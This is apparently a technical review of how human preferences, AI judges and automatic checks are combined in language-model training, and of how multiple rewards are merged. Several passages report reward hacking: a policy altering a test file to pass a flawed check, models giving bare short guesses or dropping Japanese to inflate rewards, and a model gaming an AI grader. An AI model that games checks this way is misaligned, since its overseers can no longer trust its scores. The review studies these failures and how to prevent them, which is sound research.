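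Shi, Christ and colleagues (2026) found that routing did much less well in *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety*. They gave 416 people and two AI models, Sonnet and Gemini, 3,957 questions relevant to overseeing AI, such as whether a model was lying or an agent's plan was unsafe. The majority answer of three people was right 62.5% of the time, and Sonnet was right 65.3% of the time. A router that picked the right answer whenever either source had it would have scored 78.0%. Shi and colleagues tried 260 combinations of questions, confidence measures and judges. Even with the best routing rule for each, routing averaged 0.3 percentage points below the better single source.

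The two studies define a correct answer differently. Xu and colleagues treated the human label as correct by definition, so sending a comparison to a person could never make the result worse. Shi and colleagues had separate reference answers, and on 15.5% of questions people were wrong and Sonnet was right. In that case a router has to predict when the person will be wrong as well as when the model will be, and neither side's confidence was a good guide. Treating the human label as correct seems reasonable for matters of taste, but using separate reference answers is more realistic for factual or technical questions.

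An AI model can also serve as the expert that judges the hard cases. In *Ask a Strong LLM Judge when Your Reward Model is Uncertain*, a reward model trained on human preferences scores the easy responses and sends those it is uncertain about to a slower, more capable AI judge. This makes sense if the reward model is uncertain because a response is unlike anything in its training data, but it also means human preferences have the least influence in unfamiliar situations.

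### Shared errors

AI judges learn from text that people wrote, and often from people's ratings, so they may repeat human errors and add their own. If they do, agreement between a person and an AI judge is weak evidence that either is right.

The results of Shi and colleagues suggest that agreement between people and Sonnet is only weak evidence that their answer is right. People and Sonnet were both wrong on 22.0% of the questions, whereas independent errors would have produced 13.0%. If every question had only two possible answers, agreement with the human majority would raise the chance that Sonnet was right from 65% to 69%, compared with 76% if their errors were independent. Agreement would be stronger evidence if there were more possible answers, because two wrong answers could differ. Shi and colleagues also chose questions that models found difficult. The overlap doesn't prove that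 Sonnet learned its mistakes from people, since some questions are hard for anyone.

A second AI judge is an even weaker check than a person, since the correlation between errors was 0.60 for Sonnet and Gemini but 0.41 for a person and a model. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) found that, in one set of 71 models, two models that both got a multiple-choice question wrong gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had picked wrong answers at random. More accurate models had more similar errors, even if they came from different companies. A model acting as judge overrated models less accurate than itself because it marked their shared mistakes as correct. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) found that even graders of two different kinds agreed with each other more than with human labels.

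AI judges also make errors that people don't. *A Statistical Framework for Alignment with Biased AI Feedback* (Xia, Xia and colleagues, 2026) lists three that Zheng and colleagues documented in 2023: a preference for longer answers, for whichever answer comes first, and for answers from models like the judge. Training can magnify such errors. Ackermann and colleagues trained a small model on school mathematics problems, with a somewhat larger model as the judge. Although the judge could see the correct answers, the small model learned to get high scores while its true performance collapsed. Gradient regularisation prevented this.

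An agreement figure can mislead even when it looks accurate, because it depends on which people the AI judge is compared with. *Agreement With Humans Is Not a Property of the Judge* (Narayanan, 2026) compared one AI judge with two groups who had rated the same 1,600 summaries. The judge's scores correlated at 0.43 to 0.61 with those of three experts, but only at 0.03 to 0.07 with those of five crowdworkers. The crowdworkers' combined ratings were reliable, so carelessness alone does not explain the difference, and the experts predicted those ratings no better than the AI judge did. A developer who replaced the crowdworkers with this judge would in effect change whose standards the policy learns.

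Another problem is that correlation ignores the size of the scores. In *EuroExec* (2026), an AI judge's scores correlated better with people's than people's did with each other, but the judge rated the best models higher and the worst models lower than the average person did. This hardly matters for a ranking. But if the judge's score is added to that of a reward model trained on human feedback, the exaggerated differences give the judge more influence than its nominal weight implies.

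People's judgements also change when they see an AI's. Shi and colleagues showed raters three possible answers from Sonnet, with reasons. On the questions that Sonnet alone got wrong, human answers were correct 20.6% of the time with this help and 36.7% without it. A method in which Gemini split the question into parts and filled in most of them had a similar effect. The comparison is observational, so other differences between the groups may have contributed. But a designer who treats AI-assisted ratings as an independent human source is probably overestimating how many of the AI's errors the raters will catch.

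### Correcting AI labels with a few human ones

A small set of human labels can correct many AI labels if the human labels are used to measure the AI's bias. Suppose an AI judge prefers the longer answer in 70% of 10,000 comparisons. On another 500 comparisons of the same kind, people prefer the longer answer 60% of the time and the AI judge prefers it 72% of the time. The AI's bias is about 12 points, so the corrected estimate for the 10,000 is 58%. Pooling all the labels would give 69.5%, because less than 5% of them would be human.

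Xia and colleagues apply this correction to training. They fit the policy directly to the comparisons and minimise

L = L_AI(all) − [L_AI(sample) − L_human(sample)]

Here L_AI(all) is the average loss on the large set of AI labels. The term in brackets is the difference between the loss with AI labels and the loss with human labels on the comparisons that people also judged. If a different model wrote the responses in those comparisons, the method gives more weight to responses that the model that wrote the large set's responses would likely have produced.

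In tests on sentiment, summaries and dialogue, the corrected methods did better than mixing the labels without correction and nearly matched training on all the available clean labels. Some of the tests used another model in place of people. For image generators, *Debiased DPO for Diffusion Models* (2026) found that a similar correction was competitive with using only human labels, while needing far fewer of them. The correction helped most when the AI labels were furthest from human preferences.

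AI labels save more human effort when the AI and people agree more often on individual comparisons. If they disagree on 20% of the 500 comparisons in the example, the corrected estimate has a standard error of about 2.0 percentage points. The 500 human labels alone give 2.2, so the 10,000 AI labels add little.

The correction also treats the human labels as correct. It can remove a preference for long answers that the AI has and people lack, but not one that both share. In the example, people may choose longer answers too often, and the method would reproduce their 60%. To detect shared errors, designers need evidence from a third source, such as an automatic correctness check or the judgement of an expert with much more time.

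Noise in human ratings does not always explain the gap between people and AI judges. In *When Consistency Does Not Mean Reliability* (2026), nine people's ratings had an average pairwise correlation of 0.967, so an AI judge that differed substantially from them was probably measuring something else. For a task like this, a small human sample gives a clear target for correcting the AI judge. When people disagree, as Narayanan's experts and crowdworkers did, the designer first has to choose which people the AI should match.

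### What people still decide

The major laboratories seem to train their models with both human feedback and AI judgements. OpenTrain AI's *RLAIF vs RLHF*, a vendor's blog post, reports that Anthropic's Claude 4 system card and 2026 constitution describe training and evaluation with both human feedback and Constitutional AI.

When people write principles instead of labels, they still decide what the AI should reward. In Constitutional AI, people also supplied all the helpfulness labels and judged the finished models in more than 18,000 comparisons. For rule-based rewards, people first had to agree on the policy. Researchers then labelled 518 responses, proposition by proposition, to test and improve the grader's instructions.

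When an AI model does the grading, people give up the chance to react to individual cases. Someone who reads a response can notice that the instructions led to a bad result, whereas an AI grader will usually keep applying them. But people miss such problems too. In one OpenAI experiment, some annotators favoured responses that gave users at risk of self-harm the number of a US suicide hotline, which was no use to people elsewhere. With human labels, fixing this can mean collecting the data again. A designer using a rubric grader can instead change the rule, and every later verdict will follow it, including any mistake it contains.

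Written principles also move disagreements between people to an earlier stage. Bai and colleagues chose their 16 principles informally for research purposes and wrote that a larger group of stakeholders should redevelop them. Two people who would have labelled the same response differently may instead disagree about the wording of a rule, or have no say in it. The grader's labels will look consistent in both cases, so they don't show a designer how many people would have objected.

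## Combining human preferences with automatic checks in language models

For some tasks, a program can grade responses instead of a person or an AI judge. It can compare a mathematics answer with the known one, run tests on code, or inspect what an agent changed in a simulated computer system. From 2024 on, rewards based on these checks, called verifiable rewards, became a main training signal for language models. Most developers still add some measure of human preferences, because a check covers only part of what makes a response good.

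### Why developers turned to checks

*DeepSeek-R1* (2025), from the Chinese company DeepSeek, is the best-known demonstration of training with automatic checks. The company first trained a model called R1-Zero by reinforcement learning alone, without human ratings or example solutions. The reward gave equal weight to a correct final answer and to putting the reasoning and the answer in the required format. The model's score on the 2024 AIME, a mathematics competition for US high-school students, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%.

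R1-Zero learned through Group Relative Policy Optimisation (GRPO), which has the model write several answers to each question (16 in this case) and compares them with one another. Each answer's advantage, which sets the size and direction of the policy update, is

A = (r − average reward of the group) / standard deviation of the group

If 4 of the 16 answers are correct and get a reward of 1, and the rest get 0, the average reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43. The correct answers then have an advantage of 1.73 and the wrong ones −0.58, so training makes the correct ones more likely.

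DeepSeek avoided reward models for reasoning tasks because it had seen policies exploit them in long training runs (R1-Zero's lasted 10,400 steps) and because retraining them takes a lot of compute. The *Mellum2 Technical Report* (2026) gives a similar reason. Every prompt in the Mellum 2 language model's reinforcement learning data allowed an unambiguous check, so its developers did not need a reward model "whose noise could dominate the gradient signal".

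Checks on tool use are more elaborate, because an agent can cause damage while completing a task. In *What RL on Expert-Built Tasks Teaches Nemotron 3.5 Super* (2026), the basic reward is the share of required criteria the agent meets, minus a deduction for forbidden content. If the agent causes an unrequested side effect, its reward is zero at best, even if it meets every criterion. If it tries to reach the system behind the simulation, it gets a reward of −0.25.

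### What checks leave out

R1-Zero's reasoning was hard to read and sometimes switched between English and Chinese. The automatic check gave a correct answer the same reward whether the explanation was clear or confusing. The model was also weak at writing and at open-ended questions, which its training had not covered. *Practical Lessons from Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (Verma, 2026) describes preference training as the stage that teaches a model taste, with a learned judge in place of the program used in the later stage.

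The range of tasks with reliable checks is growing. DeepSeek left mathematical proofs out of R1's training because their correctness was hard to determine, but in 2026 it tested its next major model on proofs that the software Lean can verify. It is hard to imagine a program that could verify whether a letter of condolence is tactful.

### Separate stages

DeepSeek built R1 to keep R1-Zero's reasoning ability and fix its weaknesses. It first trained R1 on a few thousand readable examples, then alternated between reinforcement learning and imitation.

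| Stage | Prompts | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| First reinforcement learning | Reasoning | Correctness, format and consistent language |
| Imitation of about 800,000 examples | Three-quarters reasoning | None |
| Second reinforcement learning, first 1,300 steps | Reasoning | Correctness, format and consistent language |
| Second reinforcement learning, last 400 steps | Reasoning and general | As before for reasoning; reward model, format and consistent language for general prompts |

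DeepSeek confined preference rewards to the last 400 steps because longer training on them led to overoptimisation. In one run, the helpfulness reward model's score kept rising while the policy got worse at Codeforces programming problems. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024), a survey that has since added R1, gives a different reason, that a learned reward was feasible only once the earlier stages had made the model's reasoning robust. The two explanations are compatible, but DeepSeek supports its own with an experiment. If the last stage kept the earlier batch size of 32 prompts, the 400 steps used at most 12,800 prompts, far fewer than the 66,000 DeepSeek had collected for helpfulness alone.

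People contributed little directly to this preference reward. DeepSeek's previous model, V3, judged each of the 66,000 pairs of responses used to train the helpfulness reward model four times, with the order of the responses shuffled. The loss of programming ability is therefore evidence about an imperfect learned reward, not evidence that what people want conflicts with good reasoning.

The *Nature* version of *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning* (Guo, Yang and colleagues, 2025) reports scores before and after each round of reinforcement learning. In AlpacaEval and Arena-Hard, an AI judge compares a model's chat responses with another model's.

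| Test | Before first round | After first round | Before second round | After second round |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 59.0% | 74.0% | 78.1% | 79.8% |
| Codeforces rating | 1,534 | 1,687 | 1,746 | 2,029 |
| AlpacaEval 2.0 | 50.1% | 55.8% | 62.1% | 87.6% |
| Arena-Hard | 77.0% | 73.2% | 75.6% | 92.3% |

The first round, which used only automatic checks, greatly improved mathematics and had a mixed effect on chat. Most of the improvement in chat came in the second round. The table can't show how much of that improvement came from the preference rewards, because 1,300 of the round's 1,700 steps used only checks. The gain on Arena-Hard may also overstate the benefit to users, because V3 had judged the training pairs using Arena-Hard's own prompt format.

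NVIDIA used a similar order for *Nemotron 3 Super* (2026). It trained the model on all its checkable tasks together, then on long software engineering tasks, and finally on human preferences to improve its instruction following and the overall quality of its interactions. Software engineering had its own stage because those attempts take much longer to generate and would have held up the rest. For a smaller model, *Nemotron 3.5 Bolt 74B-A9B 24GB* (2026), NVIDIA describes preference training first and several stages of training on agent tasks after it, so developers evidently haven't settled on one order.

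### Different rewards for different prompts

The alternative is to train on both kinds of prompt at once and score each response with the method that suits its prompt. DeepSeek did this in the last 400 steps of R1's training. In *Nemotron 3 Super*, NVIDIA says it trained on all the checkable tasks together because a model is less likely to get worse at one task while learning another if every update reflects the full range of tasks.

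*Nemotron 3 Ultra* (2026), the largest model in NVIDIA's series, had a single reinforcement learning stage covering all its tasks, with 16 responses per prompt and batches of 8,192. NVIDIA calls this training on verifiable rewards, but the tasks included chat and safety as well as mathematics and code. Few chat responses can be checked exactly, so some of the "verifiable" rewards probably came from AI graders.

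Under GRPO, this arrangement doesn't require putting the two scores on a common scale. GRPO divides by the standard deviation of the rewards for each prompt, so multiplying all of those rewards by 20 leaves the advantages unchanged. The balance then depends mainly on how many prompts of each kind the developer includes. Some versions of GRPO, including the one in *What RL on Expert-Built Tasks Teaches Nemotron 3.5 Super*, omit this division, and with those a reward model that gives widely spread scores would have more influence.

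*Step 3.5 Flash* (2026), from the Chinese company StepFun, describes another way to make the scores comparable. For tasks without an automatic check, an AI model compares each response with a fixed reference response, and the Bradley-Terry formula turns the result into the probability that the response beats the reference. This puts the reward between 0 and 1, the same range as a pass-or-fail check.

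### Several rewards for one response

When signals are divided by stage or by prompt, each response still gets its value from one source, so the feedback is not mixed in the sense of Metz and colleagues. DeepSeek-R1 also combined several signals for the same response, on a modest scale. For a general prompt in the last 400 steps, the total reward was the sum of the reward model's score, a format reward, and the share of words in the reasoning that were in the intended language. For a reasoning prompt, a correctness reward replaced the reward model's score.

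Suppose two answers to a mathematics problem both have the right format. One is correct, but only 60% of its words are in the user's language. The other is wrong but entirely in that language. Adding the rewards for correctness, format and language gives the first answer 1 + 1 + 0.6 = 2.6 and the second 0 + 1 + 1 = 2. The correct answer scores higher as long as some of its words are in the user's language, because the language reward never exceeds 1. A reward model's score has no such limit, and DeepSeek does not give the scale of the reward model score it added to the format reward.

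DeepSeek included the language reward because people find consistent text easier to read, and it tested the reward's effect on a model with 7 billion parameters. Without the reward, the model mixed languages more and more as training went on. With it, the language stayed consistent, mathematics scores were about the same, and coding scores fell slightly. The developers could use a formula to represent this human preference because the preference was easy to define.

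Addition is not the only option. *G3PO* (2026), for example, ranks responses by correctness first and by preference within that.

### Separate specialists instead of a mixture

In *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), DeepSeek reports that it replaced the mixed stage of reinforcement learning altogether. It trained more than ten specialist models, each with the prompts and rewards of its own domain, and then trained one student to imitate them. The student writes its own responses, and at each token it learns to match the probabilities of the relevant specialist. The loss is

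L = w₁ KL(π, π₁) + w₂ KL(π, π₂) + …

where π is the student, π₁, π₂ and so on are the specialists, and each w is a weight. According to DeepSeek, this avoids the loss of performance that often comes with mixed reinforcement learning. For the larger model in *Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning* (2026), NVIDIA kept reinforcement learning from both checks and human feedback, but it also trained specialists, including one for alignment, and combined them in the same way.

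This removes the need to put a mathematics check and a preference score on one scale. But a prompt can still belong to two domains, such as a request to explain a proof to a child. The mathematics specialist and the writing specialist may assign the highest probability to different next words, and the weights then determine which specialist has more influence, much as reward weights would.

DeepSeek also stopped using conventional reward models for tasks that are hard to check. The policy itself now grades responses against written criteria, and reinforcement learning improves both its grading and its writing. DeepSeek says this requires only a small set of human annotations. But because the same network writes and grades the responses, training will probably not penalise any mistake that the network can't recognise.

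### How each kind of training affects the other

Technical reports rarely isolate the effect of a reward, because the prompts change at the same time. In *Where and What to Reward?*, Yin, Fu and colleagues (2026) varied the reward and the prompts separately. In each run, they trained a 4-billion-parameter base model, which had not yet learned to follow instructions, on 5,000 prompts. The prompts were competition mathematics, open-ended chat or half of each, and the reward came from either an automatic check or a reward model trained on human preferences.

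| Prompts | Reward | MATH500 | AIME 2024–2026 | AlpacaEval 2 | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | None | 71.6 | 7.7 | 4.3 | 26.5 |
| Mathematics | Check | 79.8 | 14.3 | 29.9 | 64.2 |
| Mathematics | Reward model | 78.8 | 12.5 | 34.3 | 65.8 |
| Half of each | Check for mathematics, reward model for chat | 81.0 | 14.1 | 46.5 | 76.3 |
| Half of each | Reward model for both | 78.6 | 12.9 | 54.0 | 76.6 |
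| Chat | Reward model | 79.2 | 11.7 | 61.2 | 79.4 |

Training on chat with a reward model improved mathematics almost as much as training on mathematics with a check, although the reward model was never given a correct answer. Training on mathematics with a check also improved chat, but much less than training on chat with the reward model did. A model that others trained on 46 times as many checkable prompts, from many subjects, also scored only 30.3 on AlpacaEval. On Arena-Hard, chat training scored 77.0 and mathematics training 62.8 even after adjusting for length and formatting, so longer or more heavily formatted responses do not explain the gap.

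These results seem to contradict DeepSeek's, where preference training damaged programming, but the two models had very different starting points. R1 had already had thousands of steps of reasoning training, which a flawed reward could undo. The base model of Yin and colleagues still had plenty of easy improvements left, and about 1,000 prompts produced most of its gains in mathematics and code. Almost any sensible reward may bring out abilities that such a model already has. Yin and colleagues suggest that a strong reward model may also have learned to recognise sound reasoning. Their runs lasted only 60 rounds of training, probably too few for the kind of decline that DeepSeek saw.

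The check did help slightly with the hardest problems. With an even mix of the two kinds of prompt, using the check instead of the reward model for mathematics raised the AIME score by 1.2 points and MATH500 by 2.4 (12 problems out of 500), but lowered AlpacaEval by 7.5. Some of that drop may be due to how the rewards were scaled. Yin and colleagues did not use GRPO, and they divided the reward model's scores by 20 to bring them closer to those of the check. A different divisor could have given a different balance.

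The model trained with mixed rewards did about as well in mathematics here as the one trained only on mathematics. However, R1's score on Arena-Hard fell from 77.0% to 73.2% during its first round, which suggests that training on automatic checks can reduce some of the conversational ability a model already has. A developer who starts from a finished chatbot may therefore see more interference than the table shows.

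There is less evidence on safety. Yin and colleagues tested the models on mathematics, science, code and conversation, but not on whether they refused harmful requests. DeepSeek rated the finished R1 as moderately safe, about as safe as OpenAI's GPT-4o, but that rating is weak evidence of what each reward contributed.

### Learning from what people write instead of what they prefer

People can also provide examples of good work for a reward to draw on. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2026), in *Right in the Right Way*, combine such examples with a check in a method called VARL (Verifiable and Adversarial Reinforcement Learning). They train a second model, the discriminator, to tell human responses from the policy's. The reward is

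R = (1 if the response passes the check, otherwise 0) × D

where D is the probability, according to the discriminator, that a person wrote the response. A wrong answer earns nothing, however human it looks.

Suppose that people fix a bug with a small edit 90% of the time and rewrite the program 10% of the time, while the policy makes small edits 20% of the time and rewrites 80% of the time. An ideal discriminator that sees equal numbers of fixes from each rewards a fix with the probability that it came from a person. A small edit gets 0.9 / (0.9 + 0.2), or about 0.82, and a rewrite gets 0.1 / (0.1 + 0.8), or about 0.11, so the policy learns to make more small edits. If it overshoots and makes them 98% of the time, small edits get 0.48 and rewrites get 0.83, so it learns to rewrite more often. Once it matches people, both get 0.5. The discriminator is better suited to preserving variety than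 an ordinary reward model, which would keep favouring small edits if it favoured them at the start.

Damani and colleagues tested VARL on three tasks:

- **Fixing bugs.** The policy learned from 22,000 faulty programs with human fixes, and the check ran software tests. Accuracy rose from 50% to 65%, about as high as with the check alone. VARL's edits were about the size of human ones, whereas the policy trained only on the check rewrote programs from scratch despite instructions not to.
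- **Writing stories.** The human examples were popular stories from Reddit, and an AI judge took the place of the check. VARL's win rate against human stories rose from 2% to 22%. Training on the judge alone did slightly better, but more than half of the resulting stories had an ominous tone, compared with 10% of the human ones.
- **Arithmetic puzzles with a flawed check.** The policy could pass by altering the test file. VARL raised true accuracy from 20% to 60% and cheated about 1% of the time, while policies trained on the check alone cheated more than 96% of the time, even with a KL penalty.

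Only the bug-fixing task combines a true correctness check with human work. In the puzzles, OpenAI's model o4-mini wrote the examples and cheated in 10% of them. The low rate of cheating is more impressive given those examples, but the puzzles test human input only indirectly.

Multiplying the two rewards instead of adding them made a difference in the puzzles. A cheating answer that passes the check and has a D of 0.05 earns 1.05 if the rewards are added and 0.05 if they are multiplied. In bug fixing, adding and multiplying worked about equally well, presumably because a small edit can score well on both rewards.

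The discriminator rewards the policy for resembling people's work, including by copying any bad habits that the check doesn't catch. It can also rely on the wrong feature, as it did when given whole stories: it depended heavily on their length, and the policy's stories swung between long and short. Damani and colleagues fixed this by giving it summaries of plot, style and tone, so the designer again had to decide which qualities of human writing mattered. Training was unstable enough to need careful engineering, and the method has not been tested with only a few examples.

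### Unpublished mixtures

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google do not publish the reward mixtures behind their leading models. Outsiders don't know how much of the training uses automatic checks, human comparisons or AI judges, what order the stages come in, or how the developers weight the scores. They can test the finished models, but different rewards can produce similar behaviour. A chatbot might hedge because raters preferred cautious answers, because a written rule required it, or because a check penalised confident errors.

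Reports on open models also omit details. DeepSeek says only that the weights on V4's specialists typically reflect their importance, and downloading the model would not reveal these weights. The controlled experiments use models with a few billion parameters and short training runs. Only the leading laboratories, which train much larger models for much longer, can check whether preference rewards and automatic checks interact the same way at that scale.

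## Rules for turning several scores into one update

A policy update uses a single advantage for each response, so a developer who scores the same answer with a correctness check, a reward model and a length limit needs a rule for combining the scores. The rules differ in how much of one quality the policy can give up to gain more of another. A weighted sum lets the policy trade any quality for another at a fixed rate, while strict priority for correctness never places a wrong answer above a correct one. These rules also have to combine scores on different scales, a problem that doesn't arise in voting rules that combine people's rankings.

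### Weighted sums

The most common rule multiplies each reward by a weight and adds the results:

R = w₁r₁ + w₂r₂ + …

GRPO's advantage depends only on how the responses to one prompt differ from each other, so a reward's influence on the update is its weight times its standard deviation within that group, not its weight alone. Suppose a helpfulness score has a weight of 0.8 and a standard deviation of 0.05, and a length reward has a weight of 0.2 and a standard deviation of 0.5. Helpfulness then contributes 0.8 × 0.05 = 0.04 and length contributes 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.10, so length has two and a half times the influence of helpfulness despite having a quarter of the weight.

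*MO-GRPO* (Ichihara, Jinnai and colleagues, 2025) proves a general version of this. If the rewards are uncorrelated and the group is very large, the correlation between a reward and the advantage is the reward's weighted spread divided by the spread of the total. In the example, the total's spread is √(0.04² + 0.10²), or about 0.108, so the correlation is 0.37 for helpfulness and 0.93 for length.

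They saw the effect when they trained small language models to translate English into easily readable Japanese. The reward was the sum of an accuracy score and a readability score. One model learned to avoid difficult Japanese words and eventually stopped using Japanese characters. One of its outputs, a simple English sentence, scored 0.99 for readability. An AI judge preferred this model's translations to the untrained model's only 35.6% of the time.

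Li, Woo and colleagues (2026) found in *Multi-Reward Hacking* that changing the weights, the obvious remedy, often fails. They rewarded a model with 4 billion parameters for solving mathematics problems and for using fewer than 200 tokens, with weights of 0.9 and 0.1 respectively. The model learned to reply with a bare guess about nine tokens long. At least one of its four attempts was right on 21.3% of problems, compared with 63.4% after training on correctness alone.

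Part of the reason is that brevity is easier to achieve. If full solutions are always long, a policy that writes them gets an average reward of 0.9 times its success rate, while one that guesses briefly gets at least 0.1. Writing full solutions yields more reward only if they succeed more than about 11% of the time, and a model just starting on hard problems may not succeed that often.

GRPO makes this worse because it divides by the standard deviation of the rewards for each prompt. When all eight responses to a prompt are wrong, their correctness scores are equal, so brevity alone determines the advantages. The division then cancels brevity's weight, so a short wrong answer gets the same positive advantage whether the weight is 0.1 or 1.

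A weight that is safe for one model can also fail for another. In a second test, Li and colleagues imitated a faulty grader by giving the extra reward to any negative final answer, although the correct answer was negative in only about 5% of the problems. Weights of 0.9 and 0.1 did little harm to the 4-billion-parameter model, which still solved 61.6% of problems. With the same weights, the 1.7-billion-parameter model solved 4.0%, down from 48.1% when it was rewarded for correctness alone.

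When rewards are summed, the designer only partly controls their relative priority, because each reward's spread and difficulty also affect it. But summing has an advantage when the main reward is badly measured. If a check rejects a correct answer because of its notation, a high score from a reward model can partly offset the lost reward.

### Normalising each reward separately

Liu, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *GDPO*, divide each reward by its own spread before adding:

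A = w₁(r₁ − mean₁) / sd₁ + w₂(r₂ − mean₂) / sd₂ + …

Each mean and standard deviation comes from the responses to one prompt. A final step rescales the advantages across the whole training batch. Ichihara and colleagues had earlier proposed the same method without weights or the final step. In the helpfulness and length example, both rewards would have a spread of 1, so weights of 0.8 and 0.2 would give helpfulness four times the influence of length.

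Liu and colleagues illustrate the difference with two responses and two pass-or-fail rewards. One response fails both checks, and the other passes one or both. The table leaves out the final rescaling.

| Checks passed by the better response | Totals | GRPO advantages | GDPO advantages |
|---|---|---|---|
| One | 0 and 1 | −0.71 and 0.71 | −0.71 and 0.71 |
| Both | 0 and 2 | −0.71 and 0.71 | −1.41 and 1.41 |

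For totals of 0 and 1, the average is 0.5 and the sample standard deviation, which divides by one less than the number of responses, is 0.71. The better response is 0.5 / 0.71 = 0.71 standard deviations above average. For totals of 0 and 2, the distance from the average and the standard deviation both double, so GRPO gives the better response 0.71 again. GDPO instead gives it 0.71 for each check that it passes and the other response fails.

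Another of Liu and colleagues' examples doesn't show the difference they claim between GRPO and GDPO. Two responses pass only the first check and a third passes only the second, so all the totals are 1 and GRPO gives every response an advantage of zero. They say that GDPO would give non-zero advantages, but the two normalised rewards are exact opposites here, so they cancel when weighted equally. Zero also isn't obviously wrong, since a designer who values the checks equally has no reason to prefer any of the three responses.

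In their experiments, GDPO usually did better than GRPO. A 1.5-billion-parameter model trained to call software tools had an average accuracy of 32.8% with GDPO and 30.2% with GRPO, and it used the correct format 80.7% of the time with GDPO and 76.3% with GRPO. Another small model, trained to solve mathematics problems within 4,000 tokens, scored 29.4% on AIME with GDPO and 23.1% with GRPO, and exceeded the limit less often with GDPO.

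Liu and colleagues present the method as a way to satisfy diverse human preferences, but all of their rewards came from automatic checks that compared tool calls and answers with the correct ones, counted tokens and ran code. Ye, Saveris and colleagues (2026), in *BalCapRLa*, came a little closer to human judgement by using AI judges' scores for accuracy, completeness and language quality to train models to describe images. They also found that separate normalisation worked better than GRPO.

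Unlike a pass-or-fail check, a learned score can contain small differences that may be noise, and normalising each score separately can magnify them. Suppose four of eight answers are correct and score 1 for correctness, while the others score 0. A reward model gives one wrong answer 0.52 and the other seven answers 0.50. With equal weights, a plain sum gives that wrong answer 0.52 and each correct one 1.50. If the two scores are normalised separately before they are added, the wrong answer gets an advantage of 1.54 and each correct one gets 0.58, so a difference of 0.02 in the learned score outweighs correctness.

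Equal influence also doesn't make the rewards equally easy to earn. In Liu and colleagues' mathematics runs, both methods reached a nearly perfect length score within about 100 steps while correctness fell, though correctness recovered better with GDPO. In Li and colleagues' brevity test, separate normalisation led to the same nine-token guesses as a plain sum. This rule gives every reward the same priority unless the designer chooses other weights, so a badly measured reward keeps its full influence even on prompts where its scores don't reflect real differences between the responses.

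### Making one reward depend on another

A designer who wants short answers only if they are correct can say so directly by using a gate. The second reward counts only if the first reaches a threshold t:

r₂ counts as r₂ if r₁ ≥ t, and as 0 otherwise

If correctness and brevity are each worth 1 point, but brevity counts only when the answer is correct, a wrong answer earns 0 whatever its length, a long correct answer earns 1, and a short correct answer earns 2.

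Liu and colleagues tried gating the length reward after finding that changing its weight had little effect. With GRPO, cutting the weight from 1 to 0.75 or 0.5 changed the share of AIME answers over the length limit by less than half a percentage point. Gating, which gave the length reward only to correct answers, had a much larger effect on a model with 7 billion parameters.

| Further training | AIME accuracy | Answers over 4,000 tokens |
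|---|---|---|
| None | 55.4% | 85.6% |
| GRPO | 50.2% | 2.1% |
| GDPO | 53.1% | 0.2% |
| GRPO with a gate | 53.3% | 29.2% |
| GDPO with a gate | 57.7% | 12.3% |

Both methods lost accuracy without the gate. With the gate, GDPO was more accurate than the original model and still kept most answers within the limit.

Li and colleagues use a similar rule:

R = r₁(1 + λr₂) / (1 + λ)

With λ = 1, a wrong answer scores 0, a correct one that misses the second reward scores 0.5, and a correct one that also gets the second reward scores 1. The table shows how often the 4-billion-parameter model solved a problem in at least one of four attempts.

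| Rule | Solved, with brevity reward | Average tokens, with brevity reward | Solved, with negative-answer reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness only | 63.4% | 310 | 63.4% |
| Equal sum | 22.0% | 9 | 4.1% |
| Weights of 0.9 and 0.1 | 21.3% | 9 | 61.6% |
| Separate normalisation | 21.7% | 9 | 2.1% |
| Gate | 58.1% | 175 | 63.2% |

The gate stops the policy from earning anything with a wrong answer, but the policy can still trade accuracy for brevity across many prompts. With λ = 1, a policy that is right 90% of the time and always gives long answers earns an average of 0.45, while one that is right 60% of the time and always gives short answers earns 0.60. Reducing λ to 0.1 raises the first policy's average to 0.82 and leaves the second at 0.60. The size of the second reward therefore still matters, which may explain why the gate lowered the result by about 5 points in the brevity test.

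Usually the designer decides which reward controls the gate. Li and colleagues instead train the model briefly on each reward alone and choose the one that moves the policy least from its starting point. They reason that a reward with an easy shortcut will move the policy towards strange behaviour. In their tests, this method always chose the correctness reward. The method seems less suitable for human feedback, because a reward model that gives high scores to whatever the policy already does would also move it very little. They acknowledge that a small change in the policy does not show that a reward matches what the designer wants.

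A gate can also act as a veto. In *Can the Environment Speak for Itself?*, Song, Wu and colleagues (2026) trained a model to talk with simulated dementia patients. They ranked each conversation on five measures, including progress with the care task and changes in the patient's distress. If an AI judge found a safety violation, they discarded the ranks and gave the conversation a fixed advantage of −λ. They say this puts every unsafe conversation below every safe one in its group, but that is guaranteed only if λ is above 5, because each rank lies between −1 and 1 and a safe conversation can score as low as −5.

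Errors in the controlling reward do more damage here than when rewards are summed. If the safety judge wrongly flags a conversation, the other scores for it don't count. If the judge misses a violation, the unsafe conversation is scored like any other.

### Strict priority

*G3PO* ranks responses by correctness and uses a second score only to order those with the same result. It then turns each rank into an advantage:

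A = 2 − 4(ρ − 1) / (G − 1)

Here ρ is the response's rank, where 1 is the best, and G is the number of responses in the group. Responses that tie on both measures each get the average of their ranks. The second score comes from a process reward model, which rates each step of the reasoning.

A weighted sum can also rank correct answers above wrong ones if correctness has enough weight. Let the total be α times correctness (1 if correct, 0 if wrong) plus (1 − α) times a score between 0 and 1. In the worst case the correct answer scores 0 and the wrong one scores 1, so their totals are α and 1 − α. The correct answer is certain to rank higher only if α is above 0.5.

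Suppose a correct answer scores 0.1 and a wrong one scores 0.95. With α = 0.4, the correct answer gets a combined score of 0.4 + 0.06 = 0.46, and the wrong one gets a higher score of 0.57. The table adds another correct answer and another wrong one to the group.

| Answer | Score | Sum, α = 0.4 | Sum, α = 0.8 | GRPO advantage, α = 0.8 | G3PO advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 0.80 | 0.88 | 0.96 | 1.01 | 2.00 |
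| Correct | 0.10 | 0.46 | 0.82 | 0.70 | 0.67 |
| Wrong | 0.95 | 0.57 | 0.19 | −0.71 | −0.67 |
| Wrong | 0.30 | 0.18 | 0.06 | −1.00 | −2.00 |

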